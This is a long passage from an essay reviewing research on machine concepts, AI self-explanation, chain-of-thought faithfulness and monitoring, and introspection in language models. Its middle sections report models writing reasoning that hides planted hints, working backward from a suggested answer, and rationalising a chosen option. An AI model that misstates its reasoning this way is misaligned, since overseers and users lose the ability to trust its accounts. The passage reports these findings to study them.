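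Proxies can match sophisticated scientific concepts. In a 2018 study, physicists trained a network to recognise simulated collisions that produced a hypothetical particle. They then reweighted the data so that the particle's mass no longer distinguished these collisions from ordinary ones. In one version of the simulation, the network's performance fell to chance. In another, it fell to chance only after the physicists also removed information about the angles at which other particles flew off. The network evidently relied on both quantities, which physicists normally calculate from simpler measurements.

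Another network, SciNet, had to predict a pendulum's future position from its past positions, with only three units in its narrowest layer. After training, one unit's activity varied with the damping of the swing and another's with the spring constant, a measure of the force pulling the pendulum back. The third was barely active. Physicists use the same two constants in their equation for the pendulum. But the researchers recognised them only because they already knew what to plot the units against, and Boge doubts that anyone would recognise a concept as strange as quantum entanglement this way if physics had not yet discovered it.

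The "Actually Smart Hans" problem takes its name from Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from its trainer. Researchers often worry that a network, like Clever Hans, gets the right answers for reasons that will fail elsewhere. In the "Actually Smart Hans" problem, the network relies on a pattern that does hold in new cases, but scientists lack the concept they would need to see why it succeeds or to build a theory of their own.

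Boge resists saying that such a network has an alien concept, because tiny changes can upset the patterns that networks use. In a famous example, faint noise made a network classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon. If a fugitive got past a police officer by putting on a little make-up, Boge writes, nobody would explain it by saying that the officer had an alien concept. The comparison is persuasive about the panda but does not address the main worry. Boge himself cites evidence that some of these fragile patterns are good predictors on new data, and a pattern can be real even if a network detects it unreliably.

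Boge's physics examples all involve quantities that physicists had already defined, so they show that networks can form useful stand-ins, but not that any existing network is ahead of science in this way. He says only that this could easily happen. He also argued, in an article completed in 2023, that a network without real concepts would be unable to explain its discoveries sensibly. As a general claim, this looks weak now that language models write out long mathematical proofs, but it still applies to a network that only outputs a particle's mass or a protein's shape.

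Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a reason to expect people to be able to understand patterns like these. The regularities that let a network handle new cases also allow a shorter description of the data. For example, someone who has the equation for a pendulum and its starting position no longer needs the table of measurements. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi also admit that a shorter description isn't always a clearer one, since a compressed computer file is not obviously easier to understand than the original. SciNet's two active units described the pendulum very briefly, but they would have meant little to someone who had never heard of damping.

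### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that were absent from human chess, then tested whether four of the world's best players could learn them. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that someone can pass on to another player, human or machine, to help with a task.

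Like AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero combines a network with a search through possible continuations. For each starting position, Schut and colleagues took the continuation that AlphaZero rated best and several that it rated clearly worse. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in a hidden layer, and looked for the direction with the most zero components along which positions in the best continuation scored higher than those in the worse ones.

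Suppose the layer has two units. The best continuation passes through the states (3, 1) and (4, 2), and a worse one passes through (1, 2) and (2, 3). The direction (1, 0) picks out the first number in each state. It qualifies because that number is higher along the best continuation at both steps, 3 against 1 and then 4 against 2. The direction (0, 1) fails because it picks out the second number, which is lower along the best continuation at both steps. Schut and colleagues also allowed the reverse case, in which a good plan works by avoiding something.

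Many directions found like this are useless, already familiar to people or specific to one position. Schut and colleagues therefore narrowed them down in several ways:

- **Difficulty.** They worked only with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one of them distinctly stronger, disagreed about the best move.
- **Teachability.** For each concept they chose an earlier version of AlphaZero as a pupil, one that picked the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the example positions. They trained the pupil on some of the examples and tested it on others. Pupils learned a concept faster from its own examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
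- **Novelty.** They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and another 17,184 from human games through the network. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than the same number of patterns from human games. This eliminated 27.1% of the remainder, so about 1.7% of the original candidates survived.

A simpler count gave the novelty test some support. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and those from human games in 7,857, even though the positions themselves varied about equally. But the novelty test measures what people have played, which can differ from what they know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but avoid it because it is risky against a human opponent.

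*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, names the four players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who have all held a world championship title of some kind. Each player first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

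| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. In AlphaZero's plan, the bishop first went elsewhere to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing, which weakened the enemy king, and then retreated to the same square. In one continuation, this let White give up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together, and still have the better game. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept, then two of four new ones after studying AlphaZero's continuations. The grandmaster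 called one of AlphaZero's moves "useful" but a later advance in the same plan "not natural".

Another concept involved gaining space on the board even when behind in material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the training but rejected its move in a puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues concluded that the player had probably not learned this concept. They also noticed that the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments on the final puzzles but chose another, which counted as wrong.

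The sample is very small, and Schut and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept. They report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, but their counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about one time in nine.

The grandmasters also had no comparison group. Some of the pupil networks trained on random positions for comparison, but every grandmaster studied the concepts that the final test covered. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the training may just have encouraged the players to look for surprising moves. They think this is less likely with grandmasters, who search for such moves all the time. The study could have tested this possibility by giving some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles.

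It is also unclear how new the concepts were. Schut and colleagues compared one of them with concepts that people had already labelled, and found that it was most strongly linked to controlling space and recapturing pieces. They describe AlphaZero as combining known ideas in unfamiliar ways and giving less weight to material. AlphaZero also plays without a clock or any reason to finish quickly, whereas people often choose safer moves that they can calculate in time. Some of the differences may therefore be in judgement rather than concepts, and Davidson's argument about the yawl suggests there may be no general way to separate the two.

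Even so, the study is the most direct evidence against the claim that people could never acquire a network's concepts. Although AlphaZero is the sort of system that best suits Fazi's argument, the grandmasters seem to have learned part of what it knew by studying examples in a setting they shared with it, much as Kuhn's students learned the word "force". But the evidence covers only concepts that had passed a test of teachability. The discarded 97.6% may include some that nobody could learn, and the method could find only concepts that correspond to a single direction.

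### Inventing words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples and had no word for what they learned. Schut and colleagues suggest that a new concept may need a new word, because any description in existing words will make it sound like something familiar. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim's main proposal is that researchers coin words both for human concepts that machines should learn and for machine concepts that people should learn.

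Hewitt and colleagues argue that a good word is precise enough to be informative and general enough to be reused. "Doomscrolling" is both, but a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would be too specific to reuse. New words also combine with old ones, as "house" does in "houseboat". New names can also help researchers avoid wishful thinking. OpenAI researchers found a unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it a "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather give it a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

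One objection is that people can describe a new thing with the words they have. Hewitt and colleagues largely accept this, granting that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, though the description might be very long. Their title therefore overstates their argument, which is that communication would be slow and clumsy without new words. That is still a serious practical problem, because nobody can reason easily with a concept that takes a page to state.

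Researchers create a word by adding a new item to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word as a list of numbers. Training changes only the new word's list, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent. Each training example pairs a request containing the word with one answer to encourage and another to discourage, and the word comes to mean whatever distinguishes the encouraged answers from the discouraged ones.

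Two of their three small tests, all on versions of Google's model Gemma, taught the model a human concept through a new word. One word made Gemma much more likely to keep to a requested length. The other made its answers more varied. Without that word, Gemma usually said 5 or 7 when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target, while ten truly random guesses would have a 69% chance. With the word, its guesses were far more varied.

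Only the remaining test passed a concept from machine to human. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma write several answers to each question and score them, then trained a new word to capture the difference between its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Gemma wrote an effusive recipe when asked for one that was extremely good in this sense. It refused to give a recipe when asked for one that was extremely "not good", and refusals were often among the answers it scored lowest. On average, Gemma gave its answers to the first kind of request 3.8 out of 5 and its answers to the second kind 3.2. People learned something about the model's standards, but they could state it in ordinary English, and nobody tested whether a person could use the new word to predict the scores.

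In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) ran larger tests and asked the model what its new words meant. They trained words for seven simple properties, such as brevity, flattery and wrong answers. On average, using a word moved the model's answers 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to that of the training examples. When they replaced the word with the model's own description of it, the answers moved 83% of the way. The best single-word synonym moved them only 39% of the way.

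The averages hide some failures. One word made the model use "like" constantly and reproduced the training examples almost exactly, but the model's description of that word achieved only 32% of the effect. Substituting the description for the word is a useful check because it tests whether the description has the right effect rather than whether it sounds plausible. It does not test whether a person reading it will understand the word.

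Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for one-sentence answers, then asked Gemma for synonyms, one of which was "lack". When they asked for "a lack answer" to ordinary questions, the average length of Gemma's replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym for brevity, since people would not use it that way.

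This mismatch between human and machine vocabularies is real, and two models shared it. But people can learn the odd usage from a single sentence, and it expresses the ordinary concept of brevity. People had also picked the seven properties in advance. A better candidate for a machine concept is a word that Hewitt and colleagues trained to make a model produce answers to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability. People can use such a word, like Cappelen and Dever's "gloobish", without knowing what the things it picks out have in common.

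### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematics is different because a result can come with a proof that gives the reasons it is true. In 2026, AI systems proved several well-known conjectures, and versions of the proofs were often verified in Lean. This program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. Once Lean has accepted a proof, mathematicians don't need to trust the AI system or know how it works, though they still need to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means.

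A person can still be certain that a result is true without understanding why. Adding up the first few odd numbers always gives a square, as in 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. This can be proved in two steps: the pattern holds for the first number, and adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, to n² gives (n + 1)². A checker would accept this proof at once. Arranging the numbers as dots also shows why the pattern holds, because each new odd number forms an L-shaped border that turns one square into the next. Both arguments prove the pattern, but many people feel that they understand it only after seeing the dots.

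One of the 2026 proofs settled the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how far quantum computers can outpace ordinary ones. It implies that a quantum computer can rarely answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that the startup Physical Superintelligence had found the proof with a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model. The proof assistant Lean has certified the proof, and Scott Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had also worked through it and understood it.

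These experts learned an argument that no person had found, which is further evidence that people can understand ideas they did not, and perhaps could not, come up with themselves. It is weaker evidence that networks have concepts people lack, because language models learn mathematics largely from what people have written, and a new proof may combine familiar ideas in a new order. A better test would be a proof that depended on a definition that no mathematician had thought of and that seemed pointless until someone saw its use.

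The experts can understand the proof without understanding the model. They know why the theorem is true, but they cannot learn from the proof which internal features led the model to try one approach and abandon another. This hardly matters for the theorem, because a proof justifies its conclusion however it was found. A doctor with a scan flagged by a network has no such independent justification, so the cause of the network's output matters much more.

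Mathematicians may not always be as fortunate as they were with this proof. Lean can verify an argument too long or intricate for anyone to understand, and its rules don't favour arguments that people find illuminating. Mathematicians would then know that a theorem was true without knowing why. Boge fears that physicists will end up in a similar position, though they would not have a proof.

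## Networks' explanations of themselves compared with human reason-giving

Language models give reasons for their answers in fluent English. If those reasons were the ones that produced the answers, nobody would need to label hidden features or coin words for them, because the model would already have described its own workings. Researchers can sometimes check whether the stated reasons produced an answer by comparing the model's explanation with what they find inside it.

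### How a model adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers traced how Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5 adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path handles only the last digits. A feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 promotes answers ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

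The researchers then asked the model how it got this result. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. Schools teach this method, and it justifies the answer, since anyone who follows it will get 95. But it doesn't describe what the researchers found inside the model.

The researchers had good evidence that the last-digit feature affects the model's answers. It is also active when the model completes certain journal citations, where the model has to add the volume number, 36, to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

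The model's explanation of how it adds does not match its method because it learned to add by predicting sums, but learned to describe addition by predicting what people write about it. Nothing in its training rewarded it for making the explanation match the method.

This is not a failure of translation in Fazi's sense, because the researchers needed only a few English sentences to describe the two paths, and the model had the vocabulary to do the same. Other models may need more explanation. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* reports that Llama 3.1 8B adds with circular representations of numbers. On a circle with ten places, for example, 5, 15 and 25 fall at the same point, much as 1 a.m. and 1 p.m. do on a clock face. This way of adding is unfamiliar but not hard to understand.

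### Reasoning written before the answer

The model wrote its account of the addition after it had answered, so the account could not have helped produce the answer. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each word becomes input for the next, so the chain of thought can help produce the answer.

A model's written reasoning can also misrepresent the computation that produced its answer. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that a person had worked out the answer by hand as 4. The model cannot calculate that cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that multiplying by 5 gave 4. Inside the model, features for the suggested 4 and for dividing by 5 had produced the 0.8, so the model had worked backward from the suggested answer. When the researchers suggested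 a different answer, the written calculation arrived at that one instead. On a square root that the model could work out, the suggestion did not change the result.

The two written calculations look equally plausible. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that 16 of the 42 medical AI papers it reviewed treated written reasoning as a way to make a model interpretable.

### Planting a hint

Tracing a computation takes a lot of work, so most tests of written reasoning treat the model as a black box. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the usual procedure. A researcher asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer, say B. The researcher then picks one of the wrong options, say D, and asks the question again with a hint in favour of D. If the model switches to D, the researcher takes the hint to be the cause and checks whether the written reasoning acknowledges it:

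faithfulness rate = (switches to the hinted answer with the hint acknowledged) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

In early tests, models usually failed to mention the hints that had changed their answers. In one version of the test, a black square marked the right answer in several easy examples and then appeared beside an option in the real question. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that the best model without special training in reasoning mentioned the square in only 3% of the cases where it changed the answer. Three reasoning models mentioned it in 17%, 25% and 35%. A broader 2025 evaluation, which Young cites, used six kinds of hint and found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

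Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7% of these cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and had little to do with their size. It also depended on the kind of hint:

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
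| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

These figures are approximate, partly because they depend on the judge. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost double the earlier 39%. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A different automatic method for judging the same 10,276 cases gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. Other researchers reran the test on thirty models and also failed to reproduce the original result for DeepSeek-R1, but they came much closer when they used an older language model as the judge.

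In the same rerun, all thirty models acknowledged hints toward a wrong answer more often than hints toward the right one. Young cites a more extreme result from logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Written reasoning may therefore reveal influences that look improper more reliably than the ordinary ones that shape most answers.

Users may never see an acknowledgement. In a rough keyword search, Young found signs of one in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only 28.6% of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Many companies also show only a summary of a model's reasoning, so a test of such a model partly measures the summary.

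Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts, at fairly low rates.

### Leaving things out

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A short text can't report everything in a computation spread across thousands of units, so it may describe part of the process correctly and omit the hint.

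They took passages that had failed the hint test and replaced each with three dots. If the model then changed its answer, the passage had contributed to the original answer. In many settings, more than 20% of these passages passed this second test, and in one setting 60% did. They also found that hints partly influenced answers through written reasoning that never mentioned the hint. For example, a model that has read the professor's opinion might write at length about the evidence for the option the professor favored.

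They then looked at what happens when a model explains itself repeatedly. If c of n sampled explanations mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k explanations drawn from them does so is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If 2 of 10 explanations mention the hint, a single draw has a 20% chance of including a mention, but five draws have a chance of 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. With the professor hint, one small model reached almost 90% at 16 draws, while two others stayed below 50%. With hints in data tags or black squares, more draws hardly helped.

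Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of an explanation false, but a user normally gets one explanation, not 16. The omission also matters because the hint is what led the model to choose D instead of B. If the explanation gives only the supporting biology, a user who asks why the model chose D learns only why D might be right.

### When a model cannot do without the text

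A model can act on a simple hint in one pass through its layers, without writing anything down, but it may have to write out its calculation if following the hint takes several steps.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It chose mathematics problems that each model had failed in all ten attempts and supplied clues to the answers. The answers were whole numbers rather than options on a list, so a correct answer showed that the model had used the clue. One clue gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer was 4,056.

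METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not decipher without writing out the steps, and found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed those steps nor mentioned the clue. This count depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. In METR's illustration, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7. This counts as faithful under the relaxed definition because the arithmetic is visible, even though the model made up the dream. When METR required the reasoning to mention the clue, models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues. The result therefore shows that necessary calculations appear in the text, but not that the text gives their true source.

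A model's written reasoning may be enough for someone watching for misbehaviour. METR had a second language model read the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. This second model detected 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that had not. It did almost as well when the clues were so simple that the models being tested did not need to write about them.

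Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) ran a similar test on eleven models from six families in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*. Their main measure is how often a model follows a hint without mentioning it, minus how often it picks the same answer with no hint. Suppose a model picks the hinted answer for 5 of 100 questions when no hint is given and for 40 when one is, and its written reasoning omits the hint in 25 of those 40 cases. The measure is then 25% − 5% = 20 percentage points.

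With simple hints, it ranged from 3 points to 38, with GPT-5.5 the highest. With hints that required computation, it fell to 5 points for GPT-5.5 and close to zero for most models. The highest value for any complex hint was 17 points, for a Qwen model given a different kind of complex hint.

How complex a hint is depends on the model. Dhoot and colleagues measured how much more accurately each model deciphered a hint when it could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer at once. When the hint involved multiplying large numbers, writing greatly improved most models' accuracy but raised that of Claude Opus 4.8 by at most 12 points. Some models may therefore be able to follow a hint silently when others have to show their work, and stronger models will probably be able to follow more hints silently.

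The models usually mentioned the hints even when they didn't need to. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training encourages this habit, and they warn that different training could remove it. They also can't tell whether a model ignored a complex hint because it couldn't decipher it or because it was less inclined to follow it after spelling it out.

They also tested one model, OLMo-3, at successive stages of its training. After training on example answers, it followed hints most often but was also the most open about doing so. It often derived the correct answer, pointed out that the hint conflicted with it, and then chose the hinted answer anyway. After the next stage, which used comparisons between better and worse answers, it followed fewer hints. But when it did follow one, it more often argued for the hinted answer and presented the argument as its own. Dhoot, in *CoT monitoring still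 only breaks on simple tasks*, quotes a more candid example from Claude Opus 4.8, which had settled on option A and then wrote, "Let me reconsider the biology to justify D."

### Reports of internal states

The reasoning that models write out is mostly about the problem they are solving. Researchers have also asked models about their own internal states and can now check some of the answers.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, planted a state in a model. To get a pattern for "all capitals", Lindsey recorded the model's activations as it read text in capitals and subtracted its activations for a comparison text. Lindsey then added the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, having told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" this way. The question, as worded in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026),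 is whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. A reply that names an unrelated concept counts as a failure.

Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it detected nothing when Lindsey injected no pattern. When he injected the capitals pattern, it reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best models he tested, succeeded about 20% of the time when he injected the pattern at the right strength and into the right layer.

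Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes. That dependence must also run inside the model, not through text it has already written. The capitals report seems to meet this condition, because the model reported something unusual before it had written anything about shouting. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also changed hidden states while keeping the visible text fixed, and found that the reports changed with them. Lindsey's final condition is that the model must represent that it is in the state, and not just be pushed by the state into saying a word. If someone stimulates the feature for "love" and asks what a model is thinking about, it may reply "love" simply because that word has become more likely. Asking whether anything is unusual makes this kind of reply less likely, though Lindsey says the evidence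 on the final condition is only indirect.

Even a correct report may contain invented details. The model's report described the injected pattern as "overly intense". Lindsey warns that nobody can verify such remarks and that the prompt may have suggested them.

Other researchers train models to report on themselves. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B to describe its features, predict the effects of altering its activations, and say how its answer would change if part of the input were removed. The removed part could be a hint, so the last task trains a model to disclose a hint's effect on its answer, which is what the hint test checks for.

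A judge compared the feature descriptions with existing labels and gave the copy 76 out of 100 and Qwen3 8B, a model from another family, 70. Li and colleagues also used descriptions of whole activation patterns to predict when those patterns would occur. The correlation was about 0.50 for the copy's descriptions and 0.21 for Qwen's. Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own workings. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier relative, scored 77 on the first test and 0.49 on the second, so similar internals seem to matter more than being the same model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that a model's advantage in describing itself follows from the architecture, since it already works in its own representational space and another model has to be aligned with that space first.

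That is a good reason not to call the ability introspection in the psychological sense, but it matters less to someone who only wants an accurate explanation. A bigger worry is that the answers treated as correct in training come partly from automatic labels, so a model that learns to describe its features also learns the labels' mistakes.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains models to report behaviours they picked up in training, because models report these unreliably without it. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trains a model to state how active one of its units was at a particular word. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence that models have privileged access to their own states mixed. In one study it describes, models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical tracked their own word probabilities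 no better than other models' word probabilities.

### The reasons people give

People are often wrong about the reasons for their own choices too. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when the researchers asked for reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it could have affected their choice when asked directly.

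Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer the causes of their choices from common theories about why anyone would make such a choice, rather than observing those causes. In several experiments, outsiders who guessed what would influence a participant gave much the same answers as the participants did.

In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to explain choices they had not made. The 120 participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive face in each. Sometimes they had to explain their choice while holding the photograph. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed the switch at once in about 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% even with a generous count of later suspicions. Otherwise, they usually explained why they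 had preferred the face in front of them, and some cited details that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

Young's models acknowledged about 70% of the hints that changed their answers, while the passers-by never mentioned position. These results are hard to compare because a sentence about a professor is much easier to notice than the order of some stockings. Young did include a hint based on position, which moved the target answer to the top of the list, but it changed only 186 of almost 6,000 answers, too few for a useful comparison.

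One of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness more closely. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's reply and then asked the model about it. The model normally wrote that the word was an accident. If Lindsey also inserted the pattern for "bread" into the model's earlier activations, the model accepted the word as intended. Its account therefore depended partly on an internal record of what it had been about to write, which a researcher could falsify. The swapped faces and the inserted word are not equally easy to notice, but people and models can both defend a choice that someone else made for them.

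### The dispute over a double standard

In 2018, the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued that many people expect more transparency from algorithms than human decision-makers could provide. A judge explains a sentence by citing facts, aims and rules, and is not expected to describe the workings of their own brain. Zerilli and colleagues use Daniel Dennett's term "intentional stance" for explaining behaviour as the product of beliefs and goals. They say that because people justify actions to one another at this level, explanations of algorithms should aim for the same level rather than describe the machine's inner workings. Esposito's *Does Explainability Require Transparency?* (2023) also rejects the double standard, because explanations need not disclose anyone's thoughts.

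Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that a double standard is sometimes right. They describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people, and discuss automated driving as an example.

The human experiments support Zerilli and colleagues on one point, in that many people would fail if they had to identify the true causes of each decision they made. But their conclusion also requires explanations in terms of reasons to be roughly as useful from a machine as from a person, and a machine's explanations may lack two things that make human reasons useful.

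People can assess one another's explanations partly because they share a psychology. When a radiologist says that the edge of a shadow looked suspicious, a colleague doesn't have to rely on the radiologist's introspection alone, because the colleague has also looked at such shadows and knows how tiredness or a recent missed case can distort judgement. Even if the stated reason is wrong, it is probably the kind of thing that influences radiologists. A language model learned to explain itself from the same human theories about how people think. When Claude explained its addition by saying that it carried the 1, it described how a person adds. A model's mistaken explanation may describe a kind of process that never took place in it, whereas a person's usually gets a particular cause wrong.

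Even with a shared psychology, no one guessed that position affected the choice of stockings until an experiment revealed it. Models trained on human text also have some recognisably human tendencies, such as deferring to a professor. The gap between human and machine is therefore narrower for a chatbot than for a network that classifies scans, although the chatbot's fluency makes the gap easier to overlook.

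Giving a reason also makes a person answerable for it. A loan officer who rejects an application because the applicant's income is too low has made a commitment. If the next applicant has the same income and gets a loan, anyone can ask why, and the officer must explain the difference, change the decision or withdraw the reason. The commitment holds even if the officer was mistaken about what prompted the first decision. Johansson, Hall and colleagues later found that people who had received the wrong photograph tended to prefer that face when they saw the pair again, so an explanation that was false of their first choice became partly true of the next.

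A language model's reasons don't bind it as a person's reasons can. What it writes in one conversation doesn't change its weights, and unless someone stores the text, the next conversation starts without it. Queloz, in *Beyond Interpretability and Explainability*, points out that a model's explanation may be inconsistent with its other outputs or have no rational connection to them. Queloz regards this as a failure to be systematic, not a failure to be interpretable, and thinks ordinary users need systematic models more than interpretable ones. If a model told an applicant that income decided their case, the applicant would want to know that income decides similar cases too.

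Zerilli and colleagues could answer that a bank is responsible for its model just as it is for its staff. That is true, so the model itself need not be answerable. But the bank can defend a stated reason only if it has checked that the model acts on it. The bank can rely partly on training, conscience and the fear of dismissal to keep a loan officer's decisions in line with stated reasons, but it needs tests to check that a model's decisions are.

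Changing one fact to see whether a decision changes is easier with a model than with a person. A bank can run this test on a model thousands of times in an afternoon, but nobody can present a judge with the same defendant twice, with one fact changed and no memory of the first hearing. It is reasonable to ask a bank that tells an applicant "your income was too low" to show that the model's decision changes when the income does. Requiring the explanation to list every step of the model's computation would be unreasonable, since no person could do the same for their own decisions.

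## Explanation as an exchange between people and machines

A true explanation can still fail to answer a person's questions. If a bank shows that its model's decisions depend on income, an applicant may still have to ask whether their pension was counted or how much more income would be enough. Sociologists who study explanation as an exchange start with questions like these. Borch and Min came to them by studying a firm that trades with deep networks, and Esposito came to them through a theory of communication.

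### Communication without shared thoughts

Much writing on explainable AI assumes that the most powerful networks are the hardest to explain, so explanations require giving up some performance. Esposito quotes the writer David Weinberger, who said that demanding explanations could mean "forcing the AI to be artificially stupid enough for us to understand". She thinks this dilemma arises because people equate explanation with transparency.

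Her argument starts with the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that each person's thoughts remain their own in communication. In his account, listeners take the speaker's words as a stimulus, assume that the speaker meant to communicate something, and build their own thoughts from that. He rejected the usual view that a message carries information from a sender to a receiver.

Suppose a doctor tells a patient that a scan shows a shadow and should be repeated in six weeks. The doctor is thinking about tissue density and how often such shadows turn out to be harmless, while the patient is thinking about a holiday. Neither knows what the other is thinking, but the patient can ask whether the scan could wait until August, and the doctor can answer. The conversation works because each remark gives the other person something to respond to. On Luhmann's view, people are always opaque to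 one another, and this is the normal condition of communication rather than a fault in it.

People explain themselves when communication gets stuck. Someone asks why, and the other person says something new that is easier to respond to. Luhmann called this a reformulation "with the added benefit of better connectivity". Esposito also draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who sorted the reasons people give into conventions, stories, codes and technical accounts, and held that the setting determines which kind is appropriate. In a benefits office, for example, a clerk can appropriately give a code, such as "The scheme allows one allowance per person", without disclosing any private thoughts or the state of their neurons. For Esposito, an explanation succeeds if the other person understands enough to respond, object or elaborate.

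Esposito then applies this to machines. People usually act first and give reasons later, if asked, through a separate process. A machine's explanations can likewise come from a separate process and use different information from that behind the result. She writes that AI systems "must learn to communicate", which means answering requests for clarification about their data, parameters and results well enough for users to keep some control over them. Since this happens after the network has finished its work, it need not reduce the network's performance.

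This removes the trade-off only where an explanation produced afterwards is good enough for its purpose. If an engineer needs to know how a network will behave in untested conditions, a separate process that gives plausible answers won't help, and the engineer may have to choose a simpler network.

### Does explanation need common experience?

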